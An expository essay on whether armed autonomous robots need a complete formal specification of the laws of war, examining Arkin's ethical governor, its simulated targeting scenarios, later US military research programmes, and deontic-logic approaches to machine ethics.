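# Must Military Robots Be Given a Complete Formal Version of the Laws of War?

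## What it would mean to specify the laws of war completely

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), are the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. They bind states, commanders and soldiers. In the 2000s roboticists, some with US military funding, began to propose programs that would stop an armed robot from firing wherever the law forbids an attack. Critics replied that the laws of war are too vague, too dependent on past cases and too open to exceptions to write out in the form a program needs. Much of this debate assumes that a robot would need the whole law spelled out in advance before it could behave acceptably. Whether it would depends on what "spelled out" means.

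### The law, the moral tradition and military orders

Anyone who plans an attack has three main duties. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions require them to do what is feasible, before and during the attack, to verify the target and spare civilians. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out, all three duties appear in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 adds a duty to review every new weapon for legality before using it. Not every state has joined the protocol. Turkey reminded a UN expert group in September 2026 that it had not, according to a United Nations transcript. A designer who wanted to program "the laws of war" would therefore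 first have to decide which state's version to use.

The law draws on the just war tradition, an older and broader body of moral thought about when and how war may be fought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* divides the tradition into the resort to war and conduct in war. Only conduct matters much for an armed robot, since robots aren't expected to decide whether to go to war. The tradition's usual principles of conduct are discrimination (its name for distinction), proportionality, and necessity, which requires using the least harmful means feasible.

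The list closely resembles the law but differs from it in places. For example, "revisionist" philosophers hold that soldiers who fight for a wrongful aim do wrong even when they attack enemy combatants, which the law allows. Authors also define the same terms differently. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) explain proportionality as using no more force than the military goal needs, such as clearing a hillside with artillery and never with a nuclear weapon. This is closer to what the encyclopedia calls necessity. A robot built to the report's wording would look for the smallest force that takes the hill, while one built to the treaty's wording would have to compare the civilian harm with the hill's military value. Even the smallest sufficient force can cause too much civilian harm to pass that second test.

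Rules of engagement are distinct from the laws of war. They are a military command's orders on when its forces may or must use force, within the law, and they can change from one mission to the next. Lin and colleagues proposed programming both the laws of war and the rules of engagement into robots as a proxy for morality as a whole, partly because this avoids choosing an ethical theory.

### Weapons that select their own targets

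An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department uses nearly these words, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. It is broad enough to include landmines and missile interceptors that have been in service for decades. Some governments and scholars have defined the term more narrowly. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve it for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had none. The breadth of the standard view matters for the question of rules because a battery that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea meets few of the situations that a patrol robot in a city would, so an adequate rule set for the battery could be very short.

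In September 2026 the UN expert group agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons based on what a system can do rather than what its designers intended. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that under this description, the combination of networked sensors, analysis software and launchers that makes up "the weapon" may change from one engagement to the next. If he is right, it may not be clear beforehand which component would have to contain the rules.

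States have not agreed on what should follow. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States and Russia were among the opponents of a mandate, and the experts will continue drafting in 2027 and 2028. States agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) traces the deadlock to a dispute over whether that law is adequate.

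### Building rules in and learning from examples

Machine ethics, the study of how machines might act morally, had terms for the design problem before diplomats took it up. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished several kinds of ethical machine. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's ground-proximity alarm, has safety built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, of which adult humans are the standard example, also have consciousness and free will. Moor thought that robot builders should aim for explicit agents, but he left open whether to program them or train a neural network. "Explicit" therefore describes what the machine can do and does not imply that anyone has written its rules down.

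Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call programming the top-down approach and training the bottom-up approach. Allen, Smit and Wallach used the terms in *Artificial morality* (2005), and Lin and colleagues later applied them to military robots. A top-down designer derives algorithms from a theory or code. A bottom-up designer lets the machine try courses of action and rewards the good ones, so that its dispositions form through experience. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

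Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid of programmed rules and learning because either approach alone fails in new situations. A robot with only programmed rules may do something terrible by following them in a situation its programmers never imagined. If a robot has only learned habits, it has no rule to apply when its experience doesn't cover the situation, and a neural network's choices come with no explanation. In 2008 they expected machine learning to remain rudimentary for the immediate future. That judgement is now dated, as researchers by 2025 were testing large language models on simulated targeting decisions and scoring the results against the laws of war, as in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

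### Four demands on a rule set

Critics who say that a robot would need "complete rules" may mean any of four things. The rule "do not attack hospitals" illustrates how much these differ.

The weakest demand is that the rule be explicit, meaning that someone has put it into words that a designer, a commander or a court can read. The English sentence and the Geneva Conventions already meet this demand. A soldier's ingrained reluctance to fire on a building with a red cross does not, however reliable it is.

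A formal specification goes further and states the rule in a logical or mathematical language that a machine can apply mechanically. For every object x:

Hospital(x) → Forbidden(Attack(x))

Given the input that building b is a hospital, a program can now derive that attacking b is forbidden, and it can check this result against its other rules. Writing the formula also brings out what the English left unsaid. Under the Geneva Conventions a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for hostile acts, as a rule only after a warning. The formula therefore needs an exception:

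Hospital(x) and not LostProtection(x) → Forbidden(Attack(x))

Logicians call a rule of this kind defeasible, meaning it holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule overrides it. In both formulas, "Hospital" is a label that nothing in the logic connects to buildings.

A rule set has complete coverage if it gives an answer for every situation the machine may meet. The hospital rule alone does not cover an ammunition truck parked against the hospital wall, or a warehouse full of bandages. A single further rule, to attack nothing unless a rule permits it, would close all such gaps. Complete coverage is therefore easy to achieve, but it guarantees very little. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes general rules of this sort as able to decide, for any possible input, whether an action is appropriate. The limiting case it gives is a table that assigns each input an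 action from a list. Such a table could cover everything without containing a single moral principle, and whether its answers were good would depend entirely on who filled it in.

The hardest demand is completeness in application, which requires every term in the rules to come with a test that settles, without judgement, whether the term applies. General words have clear cases surrounded by cases they do not settle, which philosophers of law call open texture. It is unclear, for example, whether "hospital" covers a tent with two medics and a dozen wounded, a school whose gymnasium took in casualties last night, or a clinic that its staff abandoned in the spring. Lin and colleagues give a similar example from the battlefield. A robot under orders to prevent harm to people detects a figure with a knife bent over a fallen soldier, and it needs a good deal of information about context and human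 behaviour to recognise that the figure is a surgeon. The catch-all rule against unpermitted attacks helps only partly, because the robot must still establish whether the conditions of a permission hold.

Even a perfect test needs accurate, current facts. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that is a military objective only while it carries troops and has returned to civilian use by the time the strike arrives. Refining the definition would not save the passengers if the weapon's information were an hour old. The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and banning those that target people. This would not make the law less vague, but it would keep the weapons out of many situations where the vagueness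 matters.

A rule set can meet some of these demands and fail others. "In every case, do what a reasonable commander would do" is explicit and covers everything, but no machine could apply it mechanically. A trained image classifier returns an answer for every picture, though nobody can read its rules. So an objection that defeats one demand may not affect the others, and a critic has to show which of them a robot needs.

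### The argument, and where people leave it

With the demands apart, the case against ethical military robots can be put in four steps.

1. A machine can act ethically in war only by following rules it has been given.
2. For that it needs a rule for every case, and it must be able to apply each rule without judgement.
3. Nobody can state the laws of war in that way.
4. Therefore no machine can act ethically in war.

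The second step requires both coverage and application, and its appeal comes from a comparison with soldiers. Military officers know, as Lin and colleagues observe, that no code of conduct or rules of engagement covers every situation, and they rely on soldiers' judgement for the rest. If a machine has no judgement, its rules have to cover the rest too.

The conclusion also shifts from law to ethics. If the revisionists are right about wrongful wars, a robot could apply every law of war correctly and still kill people without moral justification. The argument works only if we treat the law as a good enough substitute for morality, as Lin and colleagues do, or read "ethically" as "lawfully".

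Designers of rule-based weapons deny the third step. The best known is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose proposed robot can take only actions that satisfy constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's review of Arkin's 2009 book, includes doubts from two lawyers. Philip Alston finds the idea of reducing the laws of war to "programmable formulae" far more problematic than Arkin suggests, and Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated argument among lawyers over what distinction requires. Their point is that Arkin can write the constraint down, but people who know the law well disagree about when it is met. Some philosophers go further and hold that no finite set of rules captures right moral judgement, a thesis known as uncodifiability.

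The worry also has a purely logical version. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a fully deterministic situation in which one of two choices is clearly better, but the robot cannot compute which because of the halting problem (no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop). The situation is artificial, as they acknowledge. It shows that no one can promise a machine that is right in every conceivable case, but it has little bearing on hospitals and buses.

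Few designers promise that. Lin and colleagues, following Arkin, aim for a machine that breaks the law less often than human soldiers do, which amounts to denying the second step. They argue that for a robot with a narrow task, it will be enough at first to program the basic relevant rules. Moor also denies the step, but on general grounds, arguing that people act ethically without an algorithm that covers every situation, so it is unclear why a robot should need one. Allen, in a text published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), asks more cautiously whether machines with only part of the capacity for moral decisions would be better than machines with none. The case for partial rules depends on confining the robot to the task its designers foresaw. Lin and colleagues admit that growing autonomy and unpredictable surroundings will weaken this case.

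Those who favour learned systems can reject the first step. A machine trained on good examples might act as the law requires without being given the law. It would then conform to the law without following it, since conforming to a rule means acting as it requires for any reason, while following it means doing so because one accepts the rule. Supporters of case-based systems, which decide new situations by their similarity to settled ones, more often attack the second step, arguing that the machine has guidance but not a rule for every case.

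Some lawyers object that the argument treats the machine as the party that has to comply. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert group, noted in remarks reported by ThePrint that the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Some governments think this leaves a gap in accountability and want new rules to fill it. *Warfare* (2026) discusses the related fear that criminal law cannot deter a machine, which has no guilty mind, and replies that a human still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. If that is correct, the robot need not be able to apply the word "hospital", as long as the commander who sends it knows where the hospitals are and what the weapon will do near them.

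## A rule-based design in detail: Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" is the part of his proposed robot that checks each attack against the constraints. He developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2006 and 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. The prototype, which he built with two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, ran only in simulation. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) calls the result an artificial "conscience".

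The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the robot's controller software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. When the controller proposes to shoot, the governor can allow the action, replace it with another or cancel it. In the published tests, Arkin's team paired the governor with a controller that tried to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint came from the governor.

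### The formal aim

In Arkin's notation, ρ is the robot's response to a situation, and P(l-unethical) is the set of lethal responses that are unethical. The design has to guarantee that:

for every ρ, ρ ∉ P(l-unethical)

If the controller proposes a response inside the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with a permissible one or with the null response (doing nothing). Since the set contains only lethal responses, a robot that never fired would always satisfy the formula. The formula also doesn't cover wrongs the robot could do by holding back, such as leaving civilians undefended.

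A set of constraints, C, determines which lethal responses count as ethical. The constraints must be "derived from and span" the laws of war and the rules of engagement "over the space of all possible discernible situations" that the robot might encounter (Arkin 2009, quoted in Briggs 2010, *Governing Lethal Behavior*).

This is a demand for complete coverage, but the word "discernible" weakens it considerably. The robot's perception software labels what it senses with a class of object and a degree of certainty. If the software has no class for mourners, it cannot distinguish a funeral from an ordinary gathering of soldiers, so the constraints could cover every discernible situation without mentioning funerals. A complete rule set is therefore easier to write for a robot with cruder senses, because it has fewer situations to cover.

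### How the governor stores a rule

Each constraint is a small data record. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives the rule on cultural property as an example.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule is in force on this mission | Active |
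| Brief description | A label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | A category, such as discrimination or proportionality, that sets the order of checking | Absent from the published example |
| Logical form | The condition that the program tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

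The program tests only the logical form, not the legal text. The descriptions are there so that an operator can find out why the governor blocked a shot. In this example, the text forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near it. The logical form therefore forbids attacking a tank parked beside a museum, although the text, on its face, does not.

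The prototype's hospital rule is also stricter than the law. It copies a treaty sentence under which civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, but omits the exception for hospitals that the enemy uses for hostile acts. Arkin's team would have needed a test for hostile use to include that exception. Without the exception, the robot holds fire more often than the law requires. A designer who will accept an overcautious robot can therefore avoid some of the hardest drafting.

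The governor keeps its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which stay the same from one mission to the next and can be changed only with "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement, so the robot is never obliged to shoot someone unless a commander has ordered it.

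Arkin thought the governor needed only fairly simple logic. The 2009 prototype used propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false. Arkin and colleagues later argued that first-order logic would be enough, because the required and forbidden actions are "relatively clearly articulated" in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics website, Arkin said the logic need not be deep because the material is "so explicit in many cases".

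Arkin is less confident in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where he calls the work very preliminary and lists translating treaties into a machine-usable form among the "daunting problems remaining". In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he accepts that ethical codes are usually abstract, that their terms can mean different things in different contexts, and that their rules often conflict in particular cases. The rules chosen for the prototype largely avoided these difficulties. The three prohibitions that Arkin's team published for the test missions cover mission boundaries, cultural property and hospitals, all of which concern places that a planner can mark on a map beforehand.

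### From sensor readings to permission to fire

To apply its rules, the governor needs facts in a form that its logic can use. The perception software assigns each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Each class has a threshold τ, which operators set before the mission. A program called the evidence generator combines these readings with maps, mission orders and outside intelligence, and produces statements such as "Target Is Discriminated" (meaning identified with enough certainty) or "Target Within Killzone" (inside an area where the mission allows attacks). It does this each time the controller proposes an action.

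The conversion discards information. If the threshold is 0.90, a target identified with certainty 0.91 yields the same statement as one identified with certainty 0.99, so the constraints treat them alike.

The firing algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then performs four checks in order.

1. Is the target's identity certain enough? If not, the robot holds fire and may manoeuvre to get a better look.
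2. Is any prohibition true? A single one blocks the shot. The robot reports the problem and replans, or, if the target has surrendered or is wounded, asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. Is at least one obligation true? If none is, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected damage acceptable? If so, the robot fires.

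The 2009 version of the algorithm left out the last condition. It went straight from the search for a weapon to the instruction to engage, although according to the accompanying text a failed search should stop the attack. Arkin and colleagues' 2012 version includes the missing test. The mistake was probably harmless in a prototype, but it shows that a formal rule can omit a condition already stated plainly in English.

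Question 3 acts as a catch-all rule against unpermitted attacks, so the governor can reach a decision in every situation. The design also avoids many conflicts between rules. Every prohibition forbids firing, so the robot can satisfy all of them by holding fire, and a prohibition overrides any obligation that conflicts with it. This works because the governor controls only whether the robot fires. If it also had to decide whom to rescue or which road to leave open for refugees, doing nothing would no longer be a safe choice.

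### Choosing a weapon

The search in question 4 draws on what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls double intention. Someone who attacks a military target must not aim at civilians and must also try to reduce the harm to them.

The simulated aircraft could carry a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two kinds of 500-pound bomb. Arkin's team gave each weapon made-up performance figures. Against a small convoy, the GBU-12 bomb had a 90% chance of success and endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and endangered them within 20 feet. The chain gun had a 2% chance and endangered them within one foot.

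The search begins with the most effective weapon. It goes through every release point from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" that firing from each remaining point would cause, based on structural damage and casualties. It keeps the point with the least carnage. If that is still too much given the target's importance, or if no lawful point exists, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable release point, the governor blocks the attack.

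A table sets the maximum acceptable damage for each level of military necessity, from 1 (low) in the top row to 5 (high) in the bottom row.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor may accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat them as a proposal for how many deaths a target is worth. The structure of the table matters more. It attaches no casualty figures to "low" or "high", and at level 5 it sets no limit on collateral damage at all. Levels 3 and 4 have identical consequences. A military that wanted to use the governor would have to replace every entry and then defend its choices, and the constraints drawn from the laws of war would not tell it what to write. (Lawyers disagree about whether numbers can capture proportionality in the first place.)

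### The funeral

In the first published scenario, a drone on a hunter-killer mission flies a set route over two kill zones. Its orders allow attacks on groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. In the first zone it finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues modelled the case loosely on a real event.

The drone identifies the soldiers and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator reports that the target is a gathering of soldiers ("muster"), has been identified, is inside the kill zone, and is close to a cultural landmark. The last condition triggers the cultural-property prohibition, because the simulation counts the cemetery as a landmark. The governor blocks the attack and sends the responsible constraint to the planning software, which can then inform the human commander.

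If the same funeral were held in an open field inside the same kill zone, none of the three published prohibitions would block the attack, because the boundary rule would not apply and there would be no landmark or hospital nearby. The prototype held more constraints, but Arkin's team listed these three as the ones relevant to the scenarios. Whether the drone fired would then depend on its obligations. The published obligation covers convoys, so the drone would still hold fire unless its orders also required it to engage groups of soldiers.

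If they did, only the damage table could prevent an attack on the mourners. If the perception software recognised some of them as civilians, the expected casualties might be too high for the target's importance. But if it classed everyone present as an enemy soldier, the collateral damage would be zero, which the table permits for targets of any importance.

It is not clear that firing would break the law, since enemy soldiers do not generally become civilians by burying a comrade. Most people who approve of the drone's restraint in the cemetery probably approve because it is a funeral. But the governor held fire because of the graves, and no published constraint gives a funeral as a reason not to fire.

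### The convoy

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the other kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. At the first check, no prohibition applies, but an obligation does, because the mission's orders state that enemy convoys must be engaged.

The search begins with the GBU-12. It rejects release points from which the blast would damage the hospital, because these violate the hospital prohibition, which applies at every necessity level. It also rejects points from which the blast would damage the apartment building, but only because the convoy's necessity level is too low to justify the harm. At level 5 the governor could permit the destruction of the apartment building, though it would still search for the least damaging option.

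The search eventually finds a release point that leaves both buildings intact. No release point removes all danger to civilians, and at this one the people in the taxi may die. The governor counts this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

That result depends on the mission's necessity level, a number that someone entered before take-off. Arkin's team set it at 2 because they had placed no high-priority targets in the area. At level 1, the table forbids even low collateral damage, so the people in the taxi would have been safe from the bomb. The constraints give no basis for rating this convoy a 2, so a commander or an intelligence officer would have to decide that, using information about the wider campaign that the drone does not have.

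The order of the search also matters. The drone carried four Hellfires, which by the prototype's figures would have endangered only people within 20 feet, but the search never reached them because the bomb had already passed. Each Hellfire had just a 20% chance of success, though if the shots were independent, four would have had a combined chance of about 59%. A human planner with a duty to take feasible precautions might at least have considered accepting a lower chance of success to spare the people in the taxi.

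The two scenarios also treat nearness differently. In the cemetery, the target's proximity to a protected place was enough to stop the attack. Near the hospital, the prohibition applied only to release points from which the blast would reach the building. Neither test is unreasonable, but the published constraint gives no distance for "proximity". A programmer has to choose one, and choosing 50 metres rather than 500 would change which attacks the robot carries out.

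### What the governor has to be told

The largest assumption Arkin and colleagues make is that a robot will be able to tell combatants from noncombatants reliably and estimate how likely each identification is to be correct. In 2012 they acknowledged that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they expected better sensors, faster processing and networked data to take robots past human performance. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, but the governor's decisions can still be no better than the labels it receives. If the perception software labels a wedding party as enemy soldiers with high confidence, the governor can apply every constraint correctly and still let the robot kill the guests.

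The governor's constraints meet three of the four demands on a rule set. They are explicit and formal, and they cover every case because the default is to hold fire. They are not complete in application, because other software or people must decide what counts as "discriminated", "landmark" or "proximity", and the necessity level is a human judgement entered as a digit. The governor is therefore weak evidence that the laws of war can be completely formalised, but better evidence that a veto can be useful without a complete version, provided that somebody competent supplies the inputs.

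Arkin did plan for mistakes. A second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the damage after each attack with the estimate made beforehand. If the actual damage is significantly worse, the program raises a variable named "guilt" (Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing). As the value passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, leaving it only work such as reconnaissance. In one simulation, a robot helicopter drops a bomb expecting no civilian harm, and ground forces then find two dead noncombatants.

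The adaptor's advantage over another prohibition is that it can restrain the robot after a failure that no rule covered. But it acts only after people have been hurt, and the robot in the simulation needed soldiers on the ground to find the bodies. It also depends on more numbers that people must supply, including weights for different kinds of harm, which the designers say they assigned arbitrarily. It computes less guilt for the same deaths when the mission is more important.

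Finally, a component called the responsibility advisor lets an operator override the governor. The robot cannot break a prohibition unless a person switches that prohibition off and takes responsibility for doing so. The operator can therefore overrule the robot when it refuses an order. In an online survey run by Arkin's project, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with computer experience, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

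### Later work in the same line

The governor does not appear to have reached a battlefield. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department intended to use the system, "if ever". In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, Arkin wrote that military use of this kind of technology was likely a decade or two away. By then his group had adapted the governor for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. A small humanoid robot watched the patient and caregiver together and used rules from occupational therapy manuals to intervene when their relationship went beyond acceptable bounds.

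Other civilian projects have continued the idea. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic rule check for robots that handle objects. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging only single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has drifted from what is acceptable. Arkin's guilt variable already did something similar over the course of a mission.

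US Navy research has moved much of the checking to before the mission starts. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a chart of goals. Each goal can end in success, final failure, or a constraint exit, which is used if continuing would break an ethical rule. Software translates the chart into formal logic and can prove that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to violate its constraints. A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

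This guarantee is stronger than the governor's because a commander gets it before launch and it covers the whole mission, but it rests on the same kind of assumption. The proof relies on a property called "canIdentify", which means that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a given constraint. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability and leave the conditions for a violation to be worked out separately. If the vehicle cannot recognise a hospital ship, the ship is still in danger even though the proof is valid.

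DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has more recently turned from building ethical controls to measuring ethical performance. DARPA (2024) announced that seven contractors would develop benchmarks for its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon copes with it. The contractors are not building weapons or writing the algorithms that control them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work.

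One contractor, the software company Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million for a benchmark that covers military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. In May 2026, researchers from Kitware and several partners published a benchmark of this kind in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). They break five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 observable behaviours and score these in simulation. They tried the benchmark on a drone that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them.

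The method replaces a rule's yes or no with two figures: a score for the difficulty of what the machine achieved, and a confidence for how often it succeeded. The two need to be read together, because the score alone can suggest that a machine has improved when it has done worse. In Diller and colleagues' worked example, a system passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On a second run it fails the test rated 30, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls from 100% to about 67%.

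It is also debatable how much of this difficulty is ethical. The example that Diller and colleagues set out in detail uses time of day, rain, fog and altitude, all of which make a vehicle harder to see. The framework can also vary the number of bystanders, and users can adjust the difficulty tables. Still, spotting a truck through fog shows that a drone can supply the governor with one good label, but doesn't show that it can decide correctly whether to attack the truck.

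Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, have studied how to combine ethical measures when a computer runs too many scenarios for people to judge each one. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that acceptable measures have already been found, and leave any principle that cannot readily be measured to the commander. Their software then gives more weight to whatever varies most across the simulations. They state that, as a result, casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This weighting makes sense for telling options apart but would be a poor guide to whether any of them is acceptable, so it matters that the commander chooses the final course of action.

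*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more modest successor to the governor, a "legal interlock" that denies any engagement outside the mission plan. It keeps Arkin's veto but leaves much less for the machine to decide, because the commander and the legal officer make the judgments about distinction and proportionality. If the weapon loses contact with them, the interlock works from its last snapshot, and only within limits that they or others have set in advance.

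## What happens when the rule set is incomplete

Arkin's governor holds fire unless an obligation requires it to shoot. Because of this default, many gaps in its rules are harmless, but the default does not make up for a missing prohibition.

### Missing obligations and missing prohibitions

Take any system that fires only if at least one obligation holds and no prohibition holds. Let Required be the set of situations in which some obligation to fire holds, and Forbidden the set in which some prohibition holds. The system fires in the situations that are in Required but not in Forbidden:

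Fire = Required \ Forbidden

If a programmer leaves out an obligation, Required shrinks or stays the same, so the system may fire in fewer situations but never in more. Leaving out a prohibition has the opposite effect, because Forbidden shrinks or stays the same, and the system may then fire in more situations but never in fewer.

Three rules are enough to show the effect of leaving one out. A drone must engage enemy convoys, must not fire if the blast would reach a hospital, and must not fire at people who show a white flag. The table shows how the drone behaves with all three rules and with each one missing in turn.

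| Situation | All three rules | No convoy obligation | No hospital prohibition | No white-flag prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy on an open road | Fires | Holds | Fires | Fires |
| Convoy beside a hospital | Holds | Holds | Fires | Holds |
| Convoy showing white flags | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fires |
| Single tank | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The default of "when in doubt, do not fire" works as intended for the single tank. Nobody wrote a rule about tanks, so the drone leaves it alone. But the default cannot protect the people with the white flags if the programmer forgot about surrender. The program finds a true obligation and no true prohibition, just as it does on the open road, so it does not classify the case as doubtful.

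Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) name the two possible defaults in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. Under Prohibitive Closure, an act is impermissible unless someone has permitted it, and under Permissive Closure, it is permissible unless someone has prohibited it. They recommend the first for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and the second for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. Firing a missile is a sensitive act, and the governor begins with Prohibitive Closure. Once an obligation applies, however, the governor allows whatever no listed prohibition blocks, which amounts to Permissive Closure within the scope of that obligation.

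Logicians draw a related distinction between strong and weak permission. According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), an act is strongly permitted if the code expressly permits it, and weakly permitted if the code merely doesn't forbid it. The convoy rule expressly covers convoys, but it covers surrendering convoys only because its author wrote nothing about surrender.

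The critics' demand for complete coverage is therefore partly right. The prohibitions have to be complete for any situation where an obligation applies, but the robot needs no prohibitions in other situations. A designer can meet this requirement by writing more prohibitions or cutting back obligations.

### The price of a short target list

Suppose a drone's only obligation is to engage mobile missile launchers in a stretch of desert. It has to recognise a launcher, but it does not need most prohibitions about hospitals and museums, because it would never fire in the situations they cover.

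Identifying launchers reliably can be hard when they are rare. As an invented example, suppose one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, and the recognition software correctly labels 99% of launchers and 99% of other vehicles. Out of 100,000 vehicles, it would identify 99 of the 100 launchers but also mistake 999 other vehicles for launchers, so only about 9% of the vehicles it called launchers would be launchers. For its short list of targets to protect anybody, the drone would need a much lower false-alarm rate or an area with very little civilian traffic.

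Lists of people are worse, because even the single entry "enemy combatants" contains an exception that the machine has to recognise. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* defines legitimate targets as military objects and combatants who are not *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), though fairly favourable to autonomous weapons, reports critics' objection that such weapons miss the subtle cues separating a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to give up.

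A short list of obligations can also lead to deaths by preventing a weapon from firing. Suppose a gun that guards a field hospital has orders to shoot down three types of rocket, and the enemy sends a drone of a type that the gun's designers had never seen. No obligation covers the drone, so the gun holds fire and the drone hits a ward. The asymmetry still holds, but it concerns only how often a weapon fires, not how many people die. A missing obligation can be the most dangerous gap in a defensive weapon's rule set, whereas for a drone that hunts convoys it usually means that some trucks get away, which a commander may well accept.

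### Proving that an act is permissible

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duties. It adds an operator to ordinary logic, written here as Ought(p), for "it ought to be the case that p". The other two notions follow from it: p is forbidden if Ought(not p), and permitted if it is not the case that Ought(not p). The standard version has an axiom that excludes contradictory duties:

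Ought(p) → not Ought(not p)

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. People select an ethical code and write it in English. Logicians translate it into formulas and add general facts about time, events and actions, plus facts about the setting, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then searches for a proof that the proposed action is permissible. A second condition requires robots to perform their obligatory actions, unless those actions conflict, so a robot could not satisfy the scheme by doing nothing.

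Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to supply organs for five other people, and the other could delay a patient's expensive pain relief to save money. They formalised four codes and checked which of them guaranteed the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm. One of the codes that failed was humane but incomplete. It told the second robot not to delay the pain relief but gave no instruction about life support. The search for a proof exposed this gap, which is an advantage over the governor. But the search depended on someone having already described the outcome they wanted, so it would not have found a danger that nobody had thought of.

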